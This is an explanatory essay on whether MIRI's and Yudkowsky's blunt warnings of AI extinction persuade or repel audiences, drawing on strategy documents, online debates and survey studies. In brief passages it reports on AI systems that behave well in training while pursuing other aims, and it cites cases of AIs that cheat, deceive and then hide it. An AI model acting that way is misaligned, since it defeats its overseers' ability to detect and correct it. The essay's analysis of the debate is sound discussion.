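# Do Blunt Warnings of AI Extinction Help or Hurt? The Debate over Yudkowsky's and MIRI's Style

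## What is MIRI's blunt style, and why did it choose it?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that warns that artificial intelligence may soon kill everyone on Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded it in 2000, is its best-known voice. Nate Soares is its president and Malo Bourgon its chief executive. Since 2023 they have warned the general public in plain words, with little hedging, and demanded that governments stop the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Some people who share much of their fear think this bluntness drives listeners away, while others think nothing milder could move a government to act.

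The warning concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives roughly this argument. Developers grow today's systems more than they engineer them. An automatic process adjusts billions of numbers until the system produces the right outputs, and nobody can tell from those numbers how it will behave in new conditions. Training also shapes a system's inner drives only indirectly. Evolution gave humans a taste for sugar because sugar carried energy, but humans later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides none. An AI could likewise behave well in training and want something quite different once it had more power. It could harm people without hating them, just as people destroy the orangutans' forest because they want the land. A superintelligence that wanted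 the Earth's resources would win any contest over them. MIRI thinks that nobody is close to solving "alignment", the researchers' term for getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend.

### From research to public warning

According to MIRI's January 2024 mission and strategy update, written by Bourgon, Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. It spent most of the next two decades on technical research and on building a community of people who cared about the problem. In December 2020, Soares wrote that MIRI's latest research push, begun in 2017, had "largely failed".

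That failure led Yudkowsky to write the first of the famous blunt texts, which was meant for insiders. On April 1, 2022, he announced on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". The announcement was an April Fools' joke, but he meant the pessimism. He asserted that humanity would not solve alignment and that survival was unattainable. He said people working on the problem should therefore try to raise the odds of survival even slightly, and count each improvement as a gain in dignity. He asked nothing of governments, but he defended talking openly about the danger, arguing that years of trying not to panic people had achieved little. He also advised against running through the streets wailing about doom, because he thought it would associate a true belief with people who could not control their emotions, and some of his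 critics now raise a similar worry.

Less than a year later, on March 29, 2023, Yudkowsky wrote for a mass audience in TIME. He explained why he had not signed an open letter that asked AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. He thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down the big computer clusters, track every AI chip sold, and set a ceiling on computing power that would fall as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, he argued, the others should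 be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear exchange.

Those last two clauses drew most of the criticism. In notes added over the following two days, Yudkowsky denied having proposed nuclear strikes. He meant that states should be ready to bomb a rogue datacenter even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He said he had mentioned force because laws and treaties rest on it, and a writer who asks for them should be honest about that. The article's most notorious passage was therefore deliberately candid, though many readers evidently took it in a way he had not foreseen. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

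MIRI's leaders nonetheless became more hopeful, relatively speaking, that governments might agree to stop frontier AI (the most capable systems) for a very long time, according to *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024). They had also become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time. Bourgon gave some of the evidence behind their hope about governments. Yudkowsky's article had been TIME's highest-traffic page for a week, and non-specialists had reacted more sensibly than MIRI expected. Chuck Schumer had opened a Senate forum on AI by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", an informal term for one's estimated probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but he backed it because every other plan he knew of looked worse.

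Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research program, dissented in a footnote to the same document. She thought that research remained MIRI's real advantage. She wanted it to make technical arguments, with empirical grounding where possible, to government science advisers, regulators and decision makers in the labs, instead of philosophical arguments to the public.

### The 2024 communications strategy

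Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, explained the reasoning behind the style in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, published on May 29, 2024. She starts from MIRI's goal of convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide before it is too late. She adds that MIRI still wants humanity to build smarter-than-human systems one day, once people know how to do it safely.

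Duleba also fears that policymakers, who build coalitions by trading concessions, would turn a law meant to keep humanity alive into an ineffective compromise. She concludes that they will pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they come to understand that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children. On this view, an advocate who wins votes with a softer message wins them for a law that is too weak. Yudkowsky had made nearly the same point at the end of his TIME article.

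The argument depends mostly on this step, which assumes that nothing short of a halt will do. If that is true, a partial halt may be worth little, since someone can keep building. A person who thinks safety testing or a slower pace would substantially cut the risk doesn't have this reason to reject compromise, and so has much less reason to insist on the full message. Much of the disagreement over style comes from disagreement over this premise. Duleba does make one smaller request. While support for a shutdown grows, she wants governments and labs to build an "off-switch", meaning the legal and technical means to halt dangerous development if they later decide to.

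Duleba names three audiences. The first is policymakers and their staff, because they can enact the rules. The second is the people policymakers ask for advice, especially those with a background in national security. She does not expect to persuade a large majority of recognized AI experts and does not think she needs to. The third is the general public, because elected officials want to please voters and because public talk of a shutdown brings it into the Overton window, the range of views people can voice without being dismissed as extreme. She writes that MIRI wants to "shatter" this window, not shift it. She also plans to keep talking to deeply technical readers, whom she values as MIRI's strongest advocates and because they can hold it to a high standard.

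Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic by staying inside the Overton window and building credibility rather than losing it by seeming weird. She gives three reasons for rejecting this advice.

Her first reason is that no other organization is filling the candid role. Many already take the pragmatic route, and many of their staff agree with MIRI in private but say something weaker in public. This could justify having one blunt organization even if bluntness were a poor choice for most, but it leaves open whether that organization makes work harder for the diplomatic ones.

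The second reason is that audiences have gone numb to ordinary politics and can tell when someone is manipulating them, so a speaker who plainly means what she says will stand out. Experiments could test this psychological claim, but Duleba cites none, and she concedes that MIRI finds it hard to measure how well its various channels work.

She calls the third reason probably the most important. The measures MIRI wants are drastic, and she thinks only the "full unvarnished message" could motivate anyone to take them. A politician who has heard only that AI poses serious challenges is unlikely to agree to close the world's largest computing clusters. This reason depends on the argument about compromise and is as strong as that argument.

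Duleba accepts that the approach may leave MIRI "discounted or uninvited in the short term", but writes that MIRI will keep a reputation for straight talk and a clear agenda. She also grants that a newcomer to politics is very likely making some mistakes. Yudkowsky made a similar concession the following year in an interview with Semafor, which Albergotti (2025) reported in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*. Asked whether some people would be turned off, he said "Maybe", and added that someone at some point has to say what is happening and see how the world responds.

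In the strategy, Duleba also wrote that MIRI did not plan to invest in Yudkowsky's fame or reach, "quite the opposite". His time and energy were already a bottleneck, and she wanted to put money behind a different spokesperson if MIRI could find the right one. She did not mention his manner as a reason.

### The book, and what has changed since

Duleba's plans included a short, powerful book for general readers and a detailed online reference to go with it. Both appeared in September 2025. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) assert that if anyone anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", and they say this is not hyperbole. They also write that "the situation is not hopeless", because nobody has built a superintelligence yet and people can still prevent it. They are as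 confident about the danger as in 2022, but they no longer claim that survival is out of reach or advise people to settle for dignity.

The demand had become more detailed by then. On the book's website, the answer to the objection *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own* is yes. The limit might be eight unmonitored H100s, the NVIDIA chips that AI companies used heavily in 2024, along with a ban on some research. Members of Congress had asked what legislation would help, and MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* was one reply. In a footnote, MIRI advises against stopping at smaller first steps that would only keep a later shutdown possible, because it thinks the situation is already out of hand. Its governance team still works on such steps in case they prove useful. This position is somewhat stricter than Duleba's friendly request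 for an off-switch.

Since the book came out, MIRI has kept its message but changed its tactics. Its December 2025 fundraising appeal repeated the book's central claim word for word (MIRI, 2025). MIRI planned to produce less new material and do more to help others raise the alarm with their own audiences, because its impression was that people listen better when the news reaches them through channels they already trust. Eighteen months after choosing its style, it also wanted to hire someone to measure which arguments and formats work.

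The wish for other spokespeople has partly come true. MIRI says that Bourgon, Soares and the governance researchers had done most of the talking to policymakers and national security professionals, and that it wanted more people who could do the same. Almost all the media appearances in MIRI's June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), are by Soares and Bourgon.

The same newsletter introduced AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary channel that covers jobs, privacy and robots as well as extinction. MIRI hopes that readers who do not yet worry about extinction will come for the other subjects and then take an interest in its view of the long-term danger. This is the closest thing to a softening in the record, and it changes what MIRI talks about first more than what it concludes. MIRI still calls for a global halt, both in the newsletter and in the draft agreement in its *Summary* (2026), which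 dates from May. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which would cover computing clusters with the power of 16 H100s or more. As of November 2026, the latest posts on MIRI's updates page include no replacement for the 2024 strategy. In one of those posts, a statement that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed, Aaron Scher recalls more than two decades of warnings about extinction.

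### Four things that people call "blunt"

Arguments about MIRI's style often run together four choices that a speaker can make separately.

| The choice | Example | Who wrote it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naming extinction as a possible outcome | "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" | Joint statement of 2023 |
| Stated confidence: how certain the speaker claims to be | "If we go ahead on this everyone will die" | Yudkowsky in TIME |
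| Manner: how politely or harshly the speaker treats others | "anyone talking of arms races is a fool" | Yudkowsky in TIME |
| Policy demand | "The moratorium on new large training runs needs to be indefinite and worldwide" | Yudkowsky in TIME |

The joint statement shows that a warning of extinction can win wide support without the other features of MIRI's blunt style. Its one sentence ranks extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but contains no probability estimate, insult or call for a halt. Bourgon notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, along with hundreds of scientists and public figures. Yudkowsky and Soares also signed it.

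Some people agree with parts of MIRI's message, or welcome its bluntness, without being as confident that AI will cause extinction. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees in his *Book Review* that a lot of people should be working on the problem without waiting for an emergency, but he is less confident of the outcome than Yudkowsky and Soares. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's AI center, doubts that the present course leads to extinction, yet he wrote for Yudkowsky and Soares that their proposals for global guardrails deserve serious consideration. One reader who replied at length to MIRI's strategy post on LessWrong welcomed its plain speaking but disagreed with nearly all of its claims. He put the chance of extinction from AI below 20 percent, against the 80 percent or more that he attributed to several people at MIRI, and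 thought it premature to shut down a field on such informal arguments.

Manner can also vary independently of the others. In TIME, Yudkowsky called the industry's predicament "a stupid state of affairs" and wrote that Microsoft's chief executive did not talk as one would in a sane world. The website answer about chip limits makes an equally sweeping demand but introduces it with "It does not bring us joy to say it."

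Duleba's three reasons support naming extinction and asking openly for a halt, but not calling people fools. They support stating high confidence only when the speaker really has it, since her rule is to tell the truth as MIRI knows it.

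## Does candor put people off, or do tone and certainty?

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares (2025) argues that most people who fear extinction from AI say too little about it, and that their listeners can tell. He gives two reasons why holding back might fail. First, people are good at reading social cues. A speaker who seems ashamed of believing that AI will kill everyone invites listeners to treat the belief as shameful, while a speaker who treats it as a serious threat gets a more serious hearing. Second, a mild proposal looks suspicious when it comes from someone with an enormous fear. Soares asks why anyone who expected everybody to die would propose a bill requiring annual reports from AI companies, which is roughly how he describes SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed. A politician who hears nothing about extinction may suspect another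 motive, such as protecting big firms from small ones.

In Soares's main anecdote, he urged the other guests at a dinner with an elected official to speak their minds. The boldest concern any of them raised was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with a much larger worry, that AI would improve itself until a superintelligence wiped everyone out, and that this could start in as little as three years.

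Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied in the comments on Soares's post that the story is evidence about which beliefs are well received, not about how to express them. That seems right. The official already held the belief, so the story is a poor guide to how a skeptic would have reacted.

Soares also suspects that many people mistake their own discomfort at saying something unusual for a prediction that it will go badly. He doesn't think candor gets a fair test when someone mentions extinction while clearly signaling that the idea is weird. He may be right about both, but the second point makes his view hard to test, because when a frank conversation goes badly, he can nearly always blame the speaker's embarrassment.

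### What Soares means by courage

Soares defines courage as naming what you think is the real problem in plain language, and he says in a footnote that this has nothing to do with being impolite. A courageous speaker can tell a senator that they needn't agree, offer to go through the reasons another day, and work with the senator on other things meanwhile. Soares accepts that listeners who perceive arrogance or overconfidence may get annoyed, and that this can cause a backlash.

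One of Soares's good examples is "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." One of his bad ones is a remark that everyone can agree "it'd be bad if AIs were used to enable terrorists to make bioweapons", made by a speaker whose real worry is superintelligence. The remark is true and polite, but Soares objects to it because it hides the speaker's main concern. A commenter noticed that the good examples are mostly in the first person, while the bad ones press the listener to agree, and thought this was part of why the good ones work.

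By this definition, someone who thinks the danger is much lower than Soares does can be just as courageous. One commenter who rejects the claim that everyone would die suggested saying, without embarrassment, that the threat is real and society should do more about it. Another put the risk at around 25 percent, and his hedging was also candid because it reflected what he believed. He said he couldn't honestly announce that the whole race "is ridiculous and should stop", because he thought many ways of stopping it would make things much worse. He compared this to Iranian leftists who were right that the Shah's regime should end but did not foresee what would replace it.

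Shlegeris had a different objection, to the manner Soares recommended. A commenter quoted the original wording of Soares's advice, which was to share concerns "as if they're obvious and sensible". Shlegeris thought a speaker should not treat a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't find it so. In his view, listeners then wonder whether the speaker takes them for idiots, is an ideologue, or has no idea how many people disagree. It also becomes harder for them to say that the belief isn't obvious to them and ask why the speaker holds it. He tries to signal which of his claims are easier to accept, such as "AI is a huge deal", and which are harder, such as the idea that an AI might want to take our stuff. He admitted that someone had criticized one of his own talks for the same fault.

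Soares agreed that it is kind and useful to keep track of what the other person believes, and said nobody should pretend that something feels obvious. He had been thinking of colleagues who argue among themselves over whether the risk is 25 percent or 90 percent, and then sound unsure to an official even though they all consider the situation reckless. Shlegeris doubted that this happens much. Soares still changed the sentence, which now advises people to remember how straightforward and widely supported the key points are. He kept a sharper suggestion, which is to ask dismissive people what they think they know that the Nobel laureates and the heads of the labs don't. A person could ask that warmly, but it could easily sound like the kind of put-down Shlegeris was worried about.

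### Is the certainty the problem?

When Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Zach Robinson wrote on X that presenting doom as a foregone conclusion doesn't help to solve the problem. Robinson heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, which is central to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. He was grateful to them for bringing AI safety to a wide public, but he pointed to forecasts from 2022 in which skilled forecasters and AI researchers put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at roughly 0.4 to 3 percent. He added that most people wouldn't accept even a 0.3 percent chance of losing those they love. He objected that certainty leaves no room for AI's benefits, and that focusing only on extinction hides other dangers such as mass surveillance and authoritarian power grabs. He also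 distinguished confidence based on evidence from confidence in delivery, and thought the book had more of the second.

The title is a conditional claim about what would happen if someone built a superintelligence by anything like current methods. It doesn't predict that anyone will. Someone who is 95 percent sure of the conditional and sees a 50 percent chance that such a system gets built would put the chance of dying that way at 0.95 × 0.5, or a little under half. Yudkowsky and Soares think people can still decline to build it, so "foregone conclusion" misdescribes their view. Robinson's forecasts aren't estimates of the conditional either, because they cover all the ways the century might go, including those in which nobody builds a superintelligence.

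This answers his wording better than his underlying doubt. He probably also rejects the conditional, or at least the confidence behind it, and pointing to the word "if" doesn't support that confidence. His worry about AI's benefits has a better answer, since MIRI wants to postpone these systems, not give them up. The benefits would come later, and some people alive now would miss them.

Raemon, a writer on LessWrong, defended the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in *The title is reasonable* (2025). He answered the charge that they had exaggerated by arguing that years of consistent writing show they literally believe the claim. He was less sure than they are that it is true. He gave about a 60 percent chance that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligent AI, and about an 80 percent chance of a catastrophe beyond recovery. He compared the title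 to a 1950s book called "Nuclear War would kill us all", which he thinks would have been mistaken but not unreasonable. He also quoted the book's online supplement, in which Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the title expresses complete certainty. They compare it to seeing a friend lift a vial of poison and shouting that they'll die, even though a doctor might just save them.

Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, replied to Raemon that the authors defend a narrow claim but intend a much broader one. Read narrowly, the sentence covers a superintelligence built with today's methods and understanding. Greenblatt expects developers to have enormous amounts of help from weaker AIs before anyone gets that far, so methods and understanding would have changed by then. Yet he thinks the authors mean the sentence to cover that path as well. Raemon conceded that his own phrasing had shifted a little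 between the two claims, but he held that ordinary progress at today's rate wouldn't take developers beyond "anything like current understanding."

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, made an objection about both tactics and truth.

Nanda read Yudkowsky and Soares as claiming a chance of death above 98 percent, and thought no argument about something so complex and poorly understood could support that. He said a claim of more than 20 percent would be far easier to defend and would still justify many of the same actions. He expected many readers to "bounce off" the stronger claim, and thought they would be right to. He still thought the book was probably good on balance, and that Yudkowsky and Soares were acting reasonably given what they believe. If Nanda is right, candor puts readers off here even when the tone is polite, because Yudkowsky and Soares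 could lead with the weaker claim only by understating what they think.

High confidence also invites questions about a speaker's record. In the comments on MIRI's 2024 strategy post, the reader who put the risk below 20 percent complained that MIRI's researchers rarely make new predictions about what would happen before the catastrophe, which makes their theory look unfalsifiable. Another commenter said that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write a self-improving AI in a basement, mocked the neural networks that succeeded instead, and played down the importance of computing power.

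A defender answered that people can forecast the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather two months ahead. A good rejoinder was that a climate model covering 2100 also implies something about 2040 and 2070, and that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to strike can say where it will appear beforehand. So a theory of doom ought to imply something, though not everything, about the years before doom. Someone else offered flight as a counterexample, since Leonardo da Vinci could infer from birds that human flight was possible even though he was wrong about the design.

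Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, later made a similar complaint about the book, which they consider the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom. They say it offers no testable theory. Duncan Sabien, who endorses the book, answers such criticism by saying that events are bearing out MIRI's core predictions. He lists emergent drives, deception, hacking and brittle proxies (stand-in goals that stop matching what the makers wanted). Soares also mentioned cases of AIs that cheat and then hide it. Such behavior weakens the charge that MIRI predicted nothing, but it supports the claim that training can produce unwanted aims much more than it supports near-certainty that a superintelligence would kill everyone.

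### Who is being candid?

In the spring of 2026 the debate turned to people who speak more gently. Rob Bensinger, who works in communications at MIRI but was giving his own views, had said that EA's effect on the danger from AI was probably positive, though he was very unsure. When asked what the bad parts were, he answered on X that EA had spread the habits of spinning statements for strategic effect and appealing to modesty whenever a view was unwelcome. He was criticizing Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and "a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people", meaning people around Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving. He said they play down their fears to avoid looking alarmist, and save their influence for a later moment that never seems to come. He thought experts should either give the public more or less their full opinion or leave the conversation.

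Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied that these people had stated their fears. Holden Karnofsky, who used to lead Open Philanthropy, had published a 50 percent estimate of doom and said that if everyone thought as he did, the world would probably pause AI. Amodei had given a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly" and had wished for five or ten more years. They had not said that every plan except a pause is hopeless, and Alexander thought this was because they don't believe it. He argued in turn that MIRI drives people away through poor framing and a weak sense of what its audience is thinking, and that its honesty has little to do with it. Readers often told him that he had persuaded them to take AI risk seriously after MIRI had put them off.

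Those readers' reports are evidence that MIRI puts some people off. But they come only from people Alexander's writing had reached, and anyone MIRI persuaded would have had no reason to write to him. The reports also don't show whether MIRI's framing or its certainty put those readers off.

Shlegeris thought Bensinger and Alexander both had the facts wrong. He said parts of Bensinger's description fitted Anthropic's leaders, but not the people who had worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, who had never made him feel any pressure to play down his concerns. He also thought Alexander blamed MIRI far too much for Amodei's difficulties, because most of Amodei's audience has never heard of MIRI and finds the danger implausible to begin with. Shlegeris did think MIRI was in some ways incompetent at communicating, but his main objection was that it is wrong about the risk itself, which leads it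 to make unpersuasive arguments and bad recommendations. He did not think it was a mistake for MIRI to say openly that the risk is high.

His reaction to the book fits this. According to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he called the book's first two parts the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience, but said the book left out counterarguments he considers critical, an objection that gentler wording would not address.

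Both of the others conceded some points. Bensinger called his first post "sloppy". He apologized for sounding harsher than he intended and for seeming to condemn everyone who had worked at Open Philanthropy, and said he had confused matters by putting sarcastic criticism into what looked like summaries of other people's views. Alexander withdrew his claim that MIRI has a communications strategy of undermining EA. He had assumed that if enough of MIRI's communications staff said something in a serious voice, it was in some sense official, and he apologized after Yudkowsky told him it wasn't. He still held that the "doomer" stereotype comes partly from how MIRI and the campaign group PauseAI really behave.

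Bensinger kept his main charge and stated it more precisely in his longer reply. He was asking what the average statement from Anthropic conveys, weighted by how visible the company tries to make it. Amodei gave his 25 percent figure when asked on stage, and Bensinger doubted that outsiders would know what "really, really badly" meant. Amodei had also told lawmakers that long-term risks were "abstract and distant" and suggested approaching them through more immediate ones. Bensinger found this indefensible from someone who expects very powerful AI within years.

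So Alexander and Bensinger were using different tests of honesty. Alexander checked whether a person had ever stated the fear in public, while Bensinger considered what an ordinary listener would end up believing. Someone can easily pass Alexander's test and fail Bensinger's by stating the fear once to a small audience and saying something reassuring everywhere else. Bensinger's test is better for a company that speaks to the public every day, but it is much harder to apply, and he supported his verdict with selected examples rather than a count.

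Neither test measures persuasion. An honest speaker may convince nobody, because the argument is weak or the listener feels insulted, while a speaker who conceals a belief may win the vote. People who are honest about their own beliefs can also misread other people's. In an earlier exchange that Bensinger published, Shlegeris told him that he had badly misread the philosopher Will MacAskill, who had reviewed the book. Bensinger had thought MacAskill was fairly content with how things were going. Shlegeris understood MacAskill to put the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 5 percent and to find that alarming. Shlegeris said that people at MIRI often hear "this will probably be fine, because of Y" as a promise that plan Y guarantees success. A critic who has been misread this way may well complain about MIRI's manner, even if nobody was rude.

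### When is a complaint about tone fair?

In remarks on X after the book appeared, Soares came close to accusing his critics of tone-policing, or objecting to how something is said instead of answering it. He found it weird that people in AI called him "overconfident" when they could have told the world that he was too gloomy but that everyone should stop anyway. A commenter copied part of these remarks into the discussion of Raemon's post and asked people to notice the asymmetry in whom they feel moved to complain about. Another commenter answered that he argues wherever he disagrees, so he talks about the danger among people who think AI is merely cool and about the reasons for hope on LessWrong, where nearly everyone accepts the danger. He agreed that the asymmetry was a fair complaint about writing for a broad audience.

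Raemon agrees with part of the complaint about Yudkowsky himself. He writes that Yudkowsky often talks forcefully in live conversation and comment threads, won't change frames, and has a tone of "I'm talking to idiots", but Raemon doesn't find this in the book. When people ask why Yudkowsky can't tone it down, Raemon answers that people who found new fields and political movements generally have haters, and that their irritating traits help them succeed. He gives no evidence that the traits help, and founders may succeed in spite of them.

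People who complain about tone evade the argument when they treat the tone as a reason to think the claim false, or use the complaint to avoid saying what they believe about the danger. Yudkowsky's line in TIME about fools who talk of arms races has no bearing on whether a moratorium would work, so it is no reason to reject one. But someone who says the line will lose readers who worry about China is making a claim about its effects, which could be true even if Yudkowsky is right about everything else. That claim needs evidence about those readers.

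More courteous warnings would answer some of these objections but not others. Nanda's and Greenblatt's would remain, because they dispute the claim and how sure anyone can be of it. Calling them tone-policing would avoid answering them. Shlegeris's objection to treating beliefs as obvious would disappear, since he was asking only for a different way of speaking. A softer delivery would also address Robinson's remark about confidence in delivery, but he would still think the evidence far from airtight.

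## What do tests of extinction messages show?

Nanda expected a claim of near-certain death to put off many readers, and Alexander's readers told him that MIRI had put them off. Researchers can test whether audiences react this way.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared warnings of extinction with other warnings about AI. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 people in the United States to learn which messages would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling.

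Jobs scored highest, children also scored very well, and existential risk had the lowest average score. The abstract slightly overstates this result when it says that existential risk did worst "across all demographics". Most groups ranked it last or second to last, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six.

Each message would have appeared about 3,500 times, so chance in the random draw probably had little effect on the results. Wording could matter more, because each theme had only three messages. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it pulled down the average for its theme, which was about zero without it. A clumsy extinction message could have lowered its theme's average in the same way, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme generally mattered more than its presentation.

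A high score doesn't guarantee action either. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

### What a low score means

Pollsters call this method maximum difference scaling. In its simplest form, they count how often people pick a message as best, subtract how often people pick it as worst, and divide by the number of times it appeared. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, 100 people each see the same four messages once.

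| Subject of the message | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs | 45 | 10 | +0.35 |
| Children | 35 | 10 | +0.25 |
| Weapons | 12 | 30 | −0.18 |
| Extinction | 8 | 50 | −0.42 |

The scores add up to zero because everyone picks one best message and one worst. Unless all four messages tie, at least one must get a negative score, even if all of them are excellent.

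Suppose that 10 percent of people would sign a petition without reading any message. The jobs message might raise that share to 20 percent, and the extinction message might raise it to 15 percent. Or the extinction message might lower it to 5 percent. Either case could easily produce the choices in the table, and the extinction message would score −0.42 in both. Only a comparison with people who read no message could distinguish the two cases.

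The survey gives an organizer who can use only one message good reason to write about jobs or children, but it doesn't show that the extinction messages put anyone off. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore need other evidence for their conclusion that building a popular movement around catastrophic risk could be "even counterproductive".

Their strategy also has a different goal from MIRI's. They hope that anger about harms people can already see will lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, and that these rules will then help protect against catastrophes too. They admit that the effort might get no further than measures like age limits for chatbots. Even if the plan succeeds, it offers less to someone who thinks that only a worldwide halt would be enough.

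### Do reminders of death make people defensive?

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons to expect talk of extinction to fail. First, people underestimate exponential growth, so a story of rapidly accelerating AI feels unrealistic to them. Second, they engage poorly with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. Third, according to terror management theory, reminders of death cause deep anxiety, and people protect themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. Applying this theory to the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Trippenbach and colleagues expect its boldness to catch the public's attention, but they think most people will then dismiss it.

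They acknowledge that they are borrowing the theory from other fields and have no direct experimental evidence that it applies to messages about AI. Within its own field, a large attempt to repeat one of the theory's classic experiments did not reproduce the result. In the original, Americans who had reflected on their own death showed a stronger preference for the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of an anti-American one. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) reports that 21 American laboratories repeated the experiment with more than 2,200 people. About half of the laboratories followed a procedure that included advice from the original researchers, and the others designed their own. Neither group found the effect.

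Klein and colleagues leave open the possibility that the effect is real. The laboratories collected their data around the 2016 presidential election, and at least one of the original researchers had said they wouldn't run the study at such a time. But Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, reported further failures to reproduce effects of this kind.

A more recent project did support part of the theory. *Registered Replication Report* (2025), which covers 22 laboratories in 11 countries and 3,447 people, found that reminders of death make people think about death, and that the effect is strongest when researchers measure it without delay. The basic effect is not very surprising, and the argument against extinction messages also requires that these thoughts make people defensive, which the 21 laboratories in the earlier project failed to find.

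Even if fear reliably makes people cling to what they already believe, that wouldn't clearly count against MIRI. Someone who already distrusts AI companies might cling to that distrust, and a warning that the companies are about to kill everyone would fit it.

Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss a case that is awkward for their argument. They credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with moving public opinion and policy, yet it must have reminded viewers of death at least as forcefully as a book title does. They answer that viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many had seen bombed cities themselves. This is reasonable, but it relies on their point about personal experience and suggests that people will listen to a message about mass death if they can picture the event.

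### What happens when people hear the whole argument?

Short messages leave out the reasoning that MIRI relies on. An audience at Harvard heard much more of it on March 11, 2026. Soares discussed the book for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers 89 attendees gave before and after the event. For the main question, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50 percent to 70 percent, but the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

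The median rose much more than the mean because people chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60 percent or 60–80 percent, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. The median is the answer of the person in the middle, so with 89 people it can only move from one midpoint to another. If five people answered 12.5, 30, 50, 70 and 87.5 percent, their median and mean would both be 50. If the middle person alone then moved up one range, the median would rise to 70 but the mean only to 54. At Harvard, 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The mean rise of about 6 points describes these changes much better than the median rise of 20.

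The people who moved most were those who had known least.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject. The 20 percent of experts who moved down were two people, too few to establish a trend.

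The result for newcomers is some evidence against the idea that a blunt case puts people off. None of the 15 people who had known only a little lowered their estimate after listening to the president of MIRI for an hour. But they had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and the audience was already worried. Before the event, 57 percent of the 89 put the risk at 40 percent or more. AI researchers gave a median of 5 percent in 2023, in answer to a similar question that did not assume companies would carry on unimpeded.

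The missing answers could also have affected the result. About 180 people attended, and 40 of those who filled in the first survey can't be matched to a second one. Anyone whom Soares annoyed enough to leave early would be among those 40 or among those who never answered. The study had no control group that heard a different talk or no talk. Kestin and Soares also note that attendees may have felt some pressure to report higher estimates, although the survey was anonymous. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat it.

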